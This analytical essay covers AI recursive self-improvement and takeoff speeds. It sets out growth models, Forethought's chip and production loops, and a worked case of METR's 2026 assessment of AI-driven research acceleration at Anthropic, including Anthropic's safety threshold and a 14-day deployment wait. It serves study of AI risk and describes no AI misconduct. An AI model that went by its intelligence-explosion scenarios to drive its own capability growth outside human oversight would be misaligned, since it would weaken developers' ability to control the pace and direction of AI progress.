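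The dispute is mainly about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. That alone doesn't change the condition for acceleration, because human researchers already benefit from small tests. But AI researchers that kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests could loosen the limit.

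Training the final model may also be a limit, since some of the most valuable past methods helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the laboratory has more chips for training. But they also suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because they were planning such runs, and that an AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for other kinds of methods.

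A laboratory could settle much of this by randomly varying how much labour and computing power its teams get. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How strong present loops are

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the present loop at a leading laboratory could accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

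1. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Doubling the effective computing power behind a model raises its index by about 4.5 points.
3. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. So 4.5 points must double it, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In the growth equation, this means s is about 0.56, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half. To reach the threshold, it would have to double research effort.

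Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. This is reasonable, but it rests on estimates that could be wrong in either direction. The researchers themselves think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But the 9% is an average, and if the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19%, well above the threshold. The choice of r matters as much. If r were 2.1, the highest value in the earlier table, the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, and the present loop would already exceed it.

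A METR experiment supports the lower estimates. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns diminished much less. The agents' results, however, come from a single run on one narrow task.

Any acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but only slowly at most other work. The two measures of takeoff would then diverge, with a fast takeoff inside the laboratory and perhaps none in world output.

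### More AI researchers or better ones

In the basic model, greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion, and says that a model of rising intelligence is still missing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fills part of this gap. In its model, better technology increases the research that AI can do with each unit of computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

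The difference is large when a project needs every task. Suppose people spend a fifth of a project's time on work that AI can't do. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go at most five times as fast. Halving the human share would raise the limit to ten times, and eliminating it would remove this limit.

This is one reason to separate a loop that improves weaker models from one that builds successors. Distillation makes AI cheaper to use for tasks it can already do, so by itself it can't automate the tasks that humans still do. A stronger successor may take over some of those tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it doesn't show how much faster a real laboratory would become.

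### The length of a round

If r is above 1 and gains return in full, each doubling in the growth equation takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. In the accelerating case above, efficiency would become infinite after about 15 years. According to Ord, probably nobody in the field expects this to happen literally, and the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before then.

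He also shows that the result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. Actual improvement comes in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the "generation time". Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total, while the gains add up to an unlimited total. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, this can't happen, however large the gain per round.

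If the first round of improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. But if training and testing always take at least a month, the laboratory finishes only four rounds in the first year and 12 a year after that. At a gain of 20% per round, capability would then multiply by about nine each year, compared with 1.4 when rounds took six months, but the yearly growth rate would no longer rise.

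Ord finds it plausible that growth would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement, settle at a much higher steady rate and then level off near some limit. The other main obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss is that each new model takes months to train. They answer that better algorithms could make training runs steadily shorter. Ord agrees that this could happen for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum.

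The practical danger remains even if growth is limited. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a laboratory would make ten years' progress every year.

Ord's results also make early measurements less informative. If a capability score grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the curve might never approach a vertical line. We cannot tell from a limited stretch of data whether it will unless we already know the form of the equation. Evidence that r is above 1 today supports an explosion but does not establish one. How far laboratories can shorten their rounds may be just as informative, and Ord suggests requiring them to report how long each round takes.

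The choice of scale matters here, as it does for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential if we measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Loops through chips and factories

A software loop that fades need not end the acceleration, because AI can also improve the hardware. Forethought describes one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Its estimates, which it calls very rough, are these:

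| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to produce new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops, hardware and production, are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. In the past, doubling hardware research produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, though some of that research was physical work that an AI designer couldn't do by thinking. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots' design makes the next doubling faster.

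Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together, and at 90% for all three loops. These figures assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere, so they aren't forecasts that an acceleration will happen.

Two of its scenarios show how differently the loops could combine. In one, neither software nor chip design can sustain acceleration, so progress continues at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots are building factories, then accelerates, eventually to an extreme speed. In the other, software very quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and hardware later drives a slower acceleration. After the software burst, an observer might wrongly conclude that the takeoff was over.

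Cunningham and colleagues also give a fuller model that includes the loops through revenue. In that model, growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops sum to more than 1. If the software loop now has a strength of 0.56, the revenue loops would have to add more than 0.44, and nobody has measured whether they do.

### Mediocre improvers before great ones

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes a separate argument for a gradual takeoff that doesn't need an estimate of r. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying to build AI that is great at improving AI, someone will first build AI that is mediocre at it. The mediocre version will already be speeding up research and changing the economy when the great one arrives, so the great one will have only a modest advantage over what came just before.

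The main reply is that a small difference in ability can have a very large effect once it crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky's example is that human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, but only humans built a civilisation. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work directly on the abilities they care about. He thinks they are therefore unlikely to miss an easy and enormous improvement for long. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

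The growth equation has a threshold at r × s = 1, but crossing it changes little at first. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 0.7% if the product is 0.98 and raises it by 0.7% if the product is 1.02. A laboratory could cross the threshold without noticing. This favours Christiano's view of how a takeoff begins, though the pace could still become extreme many doublings later.

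The threshold reply is stronger if s can jump. That could happen when AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do, because those tasks had been holding back everything else. Automating the final tenth of a project could then bring a larger gain than automating the first nine tenths. Mediocre improvers would still have come first, as Christiano expects, but they would have given little warning of the change in speed.

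Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave 8%.

### From the class of loop to its likely course

A fast takeoff doesn't require an AI to modify itself. The growth equation contains research labour and efficiency, so its result is the same whether an AI edits itself or builds a separate successor. A laboratory whose models train new models but never modify themselves could have a fast takeoff if r × s were above 1, or if full automation raised the starting pace enough. An AI that rewrote its own algorithm might avoid months of retraining, which is part of why Yudkowsky expected self-modification to lead to an abrupt takeoff.

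A closed loop doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold has a closed loop if each version is better at rewriting than the last, and its rounds can be very short. But Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to take off while the model inside the scaffold stays the same, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

| Class of loop | Course if the gain doesn't return | Course if the gain returns | What most limits the speed |
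|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger improves weaker | Better or cheaper small models, with no change in the pace of research | Faster research, probably gradual, because cheap labour doesn't remove the tasks left to people | The weakest step on the return route |
| A system improves itself or its equal | A better product that is no better at improving itself | Quick early gains, which probably level off if only the scaffold changes | The parts of the system that stay fixed |
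| Weaker helps build stronger successor | Better models, at the pace that people and chips allow | Fast if r × s is above 1 or the starting pace is very high; otherwise a speed-up that fades | Chips for experiments, training time and the tasks left to people |
| Literal self-modification | A single improvement | Possibly the fastest, because rounds could be very short, but it also fades if r × s is below 1 | The AI's insight into its own workings, and how many large improvements exist |

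## A worked case: AI research at Anthropic in 2026

During 2026 Anthropic published several figures on how much of its research Claude does, and from August to October it let METR examine its internal data. The figures describe different parts of the loop, so we need to identify the improver, the target and their relative strength separately for each one.

### Code, research projects and unreleased models

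By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. Tom's Hardware points out that the company reported this figure itself and that nobody has audited it. Engineers direct and review Claude's work, which presumably includes code for customer products as well as for training. The figure doesn't show whether the code led to a model better than Claude at AI research, so it doesn't place the work in any of the four classes.

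The amount of code produced is also weak evidence about the speed of research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity over quality. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks is more informative. It reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This is a gain in engineering, one of the abilities an AI would need to build a successor.

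Anthropic announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development in August. This comes closer to the self-improvement loop, because the work is meant to improve the next model. But the 26% is a share of activity, and an AI that leads a quarter of the work may contribute much more or much less than a quarter of the progress. For example, it could run many routine tuning jobs while people choose the methods to tune. If the next model is a better researcher than Claude, a weaker system will have helped build a stronger one, but the percentage doesn't measure how much it helped.

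The best evidence of a successor loop comes from three models that the public can't use, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic's staff use the most capable internal model in their work. An existing model therefore helps with the research that produces a better one, and researchers can switch to the better model without waiting for a public release.

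The models were finished one or two months apart, which suggests short rounds. The dates don't show whether each model was trained from random weights or by further post-training an existing model.

Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small model's training code 52-fold, but this was a stronger AI helping a weaker one rather than improving itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work that ended on 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures on staff and computing power, and internal survey results. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented", though Anthropic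 withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

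METR's broader judgement also draws on the interviews and the internal data. Most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it also covers doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

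A doubled pace counts as self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

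METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in starting the acceleration in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez suggests that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but argues that none of these explains why it has lasted.

Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less so far through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

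METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, of chips for training or experiments, or of algorithmic improvements left to find. It found no clear evidence of one, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

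METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

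Outsiders can partly assess the 1.9 figure because many of the models behind it are public. But the claim is about AI improving AI only because of the 80% figure, and most of the reasoning behind that figure is redacted.

The 1.9 figure depends on which models are counted. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could instead see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. A jump would make later models arrive earlier by a fixed amount, whereas a lasting change in pace would make that amount grow each year. Thomas says that other reasonable methods shift the estimate by even more than the confidence interval suggests.

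METR also lists reasons the true acceleration might be larger. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

After METR's assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a separate speed-up, nostalgebraist argues, one might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original pace by now. Instead, each company's pace has doubled once,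 so Anthropic's speed-up may be the same effect arriving a year later.

This weakens Rodriguez's argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from agents, so a new training method can raise the pace for more than a few months. METR may have an answer, since it saw how much computing power Anthropic devoted to reinforcement learning and other kinds of training, but that analysis isn't public. For now, the evidence that Anthropic sped up is considerably better than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

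### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more, because labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this research uplift at about 10. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

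1. Capability depends on software efficiency and training compute together. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She estimates a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying progress by 2 or 3 without extra experiments takes 4 or 9 times the labour.
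3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace, which brings the estimate to about 10.

The first step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose software and chips had each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while chips still contribute one, software must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, it would need to contribute 2.5 times as much as before.

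This assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration. If it caused 80%, software would have progressed at 1.4 times its old pace without AI, instead of 3 times, so AI has multiplied software progress by about 2.1.

The second step is less secure, because nobody knows how much labour matters compared with experiments. In Cotra's model, with w as labour's share of the contribution, the condition is

research uplift = (factor by which AI multiplies software progress)^(1/w)

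The table shows how the answer changes with w and the overall pace, assuming that software supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. It leaves out the third step.

| Overall pace compared with before | Uplift if w = 2/3 | Uplift if w = 1/2 | Uplift if w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 times | 4.6 | 7.7 | 21 |

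All three rows are within the range that wouldn't surprise METR.

The second step also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR's published finding is about training compute, and laboratories use separate chips for experiments. If Anthropic had 50% more experimental compute than the old trend implied, tripling software progress would take six times the labour instead of nine.

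A further assumption is that extra labour can make up for missing experiments at all. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate it can't, so no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace. If METR is right about the cause, that version is probably wrong, unless AI also made each experiment cheaper or Anthropic ran many more of them.

Cotra's third step goes in the right direction, but its size is hard to judge. In the middle of her range, software improves 2.5 times as fast and needs 6.25 times the labour. If ideas have become 25% harder to find than they would otherwise have been, the labour needed rises by another 56%, to about 10 times, and if they have become 50% harder, it rises to 14 times. The right adjustment depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration, which METR's public findings don't establish.

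An uplift of around 10 is therefore possible, but so is one of 2 or 3. Cotra herself calls her figure very uncertain.

### The staff's estimate of 12

Cotra notes that her result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that.

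METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from the company's speed. The polls also measure a different quantity from Cotra's 10, which means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking. An employee could honestly report being 12 times as productive after producing a dozen analyses in the time that one used to take, even if eleven weren't worth doing before.

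Earlier surveys had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions. When staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, the AI safety research group Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to state its own view of how much faster its researchers were working, with a precise definition.

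Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the eightfold increase in code to make a separate estimate. He assumed that each line is as useful as before and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone gave an uplift of more than 2. He says others at METR disagree.

The assumption about code quality matters a great deal. Suppose research output rises with the cube root of useful code. Eight times as much code would then double output, but if each new line is only half as useful, output would rise by about 60%.

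The three estimates are compatible, but the agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence for either, because Cotra's model would also fit much lower or higher survey results.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to extra precautions if AI dramatically accelerates its progress. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Cotra summarises, the company must be progressing, or expect to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research.

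In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of this work. It had become less confident that the speedup was below that level, because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

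METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees in part. It accepts that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it.

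That conclusion depends on the baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier pace, while METR's is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 becomes about 1.6. The second condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. The public evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic is close to its threshold, but doesn't show whether it has crossed it. McCandlish said in his reply that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

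Other readers disagreed mainly about how surprising the result was. Mowshowitz thought it matched what the labs had been saying, and was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Naam's objection

Every task in the index has a result that a computer or another model can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such tests greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. He finds that for real work at OpenAI, this length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than predicted by METR's trend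 or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff. He says benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier.

Naam used little if any data from Anthropic, because he thinks it has released less detail than OpenAI. He also measures how long AI can work successfully, while Anthropic's gains come mainly from AI that assists people. A researcher who gets quick help with fifty short tasks a day may work much faster, even if the AI could never finish a month-long project. Naam's objection is therefore weaker against METR's estimate of the present pace than against forecasts that AI will soon do the research alone.

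METR's later tests support the distinction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is an update on public models that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential.

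Designing a useful evaluation is part of building a successor, since developers have to know whether the new model is better. The tests covered only public models, however, so Anthropic's unreleased ones might do better. The pace on well-specified tasks could also double while the harder parts of research hardly speed up.

### Which class the evidence supports

Anthropic's work is a case of a weaker system helping to build a stronger successor. The improver is a team of people and Claude models, in which people set the direction and do much of the work. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

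The evidence doesn't show recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it, with a system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The published findings also don't support a claim of literal self-modification, because none of them describe Claude inspecting and redesigning the mechanisms of its own thinking.

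The gain does seem to return to the improver, because researchers work with the new models. It also returns more slowly through revenue, some of which buys chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth of Anthropic's revenue at about tenfold a year. Larger training runs funded by that revenue are unlikely to explain the recent acceleration, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

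We don't yet know whether the gain that AI feeds back into research is large enough to keep raising the pace. Suppose that a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and has just risen by 20. That single year could reflect a one-time increase in pace from AI assistance, in which case the next two years might bring 20 points each. It could also mean that each new model makes research faster than the last one did, in which case the next two years might bring 40 points and then 80.

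Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. METR considers a further acceleration a significant risk, but nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line in Anthropic's scores since the change in late 2025. The rise in published estimates from 1.7 to 1.9 doesn't show who is right, because it came from adding models to the calculation. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research effort, and Anthropic has published only staff estimates of that.

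One of Amodei's new rules could help measure it. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment researchers can use it immediately. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

If a round takes six weeks, a two-week wait could cut the number of rounds in a year by a quarter. If a round takes three months, the cut is about 13%. In both cases, progress would fall by less than the number of rounds, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

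The wait also allows a comparison, because one group of researchers gets the new model two weeks before another. Anthropic could record how much each group's output changes when it gets access, and repeat this with every new model. The results would be rough, because two weeks is too short to judge most research ideas and safety work differs from capabilities work. But if the gain from switching to the newest model grew with each generation, that would be direct evidence that the loop is getting stronger.
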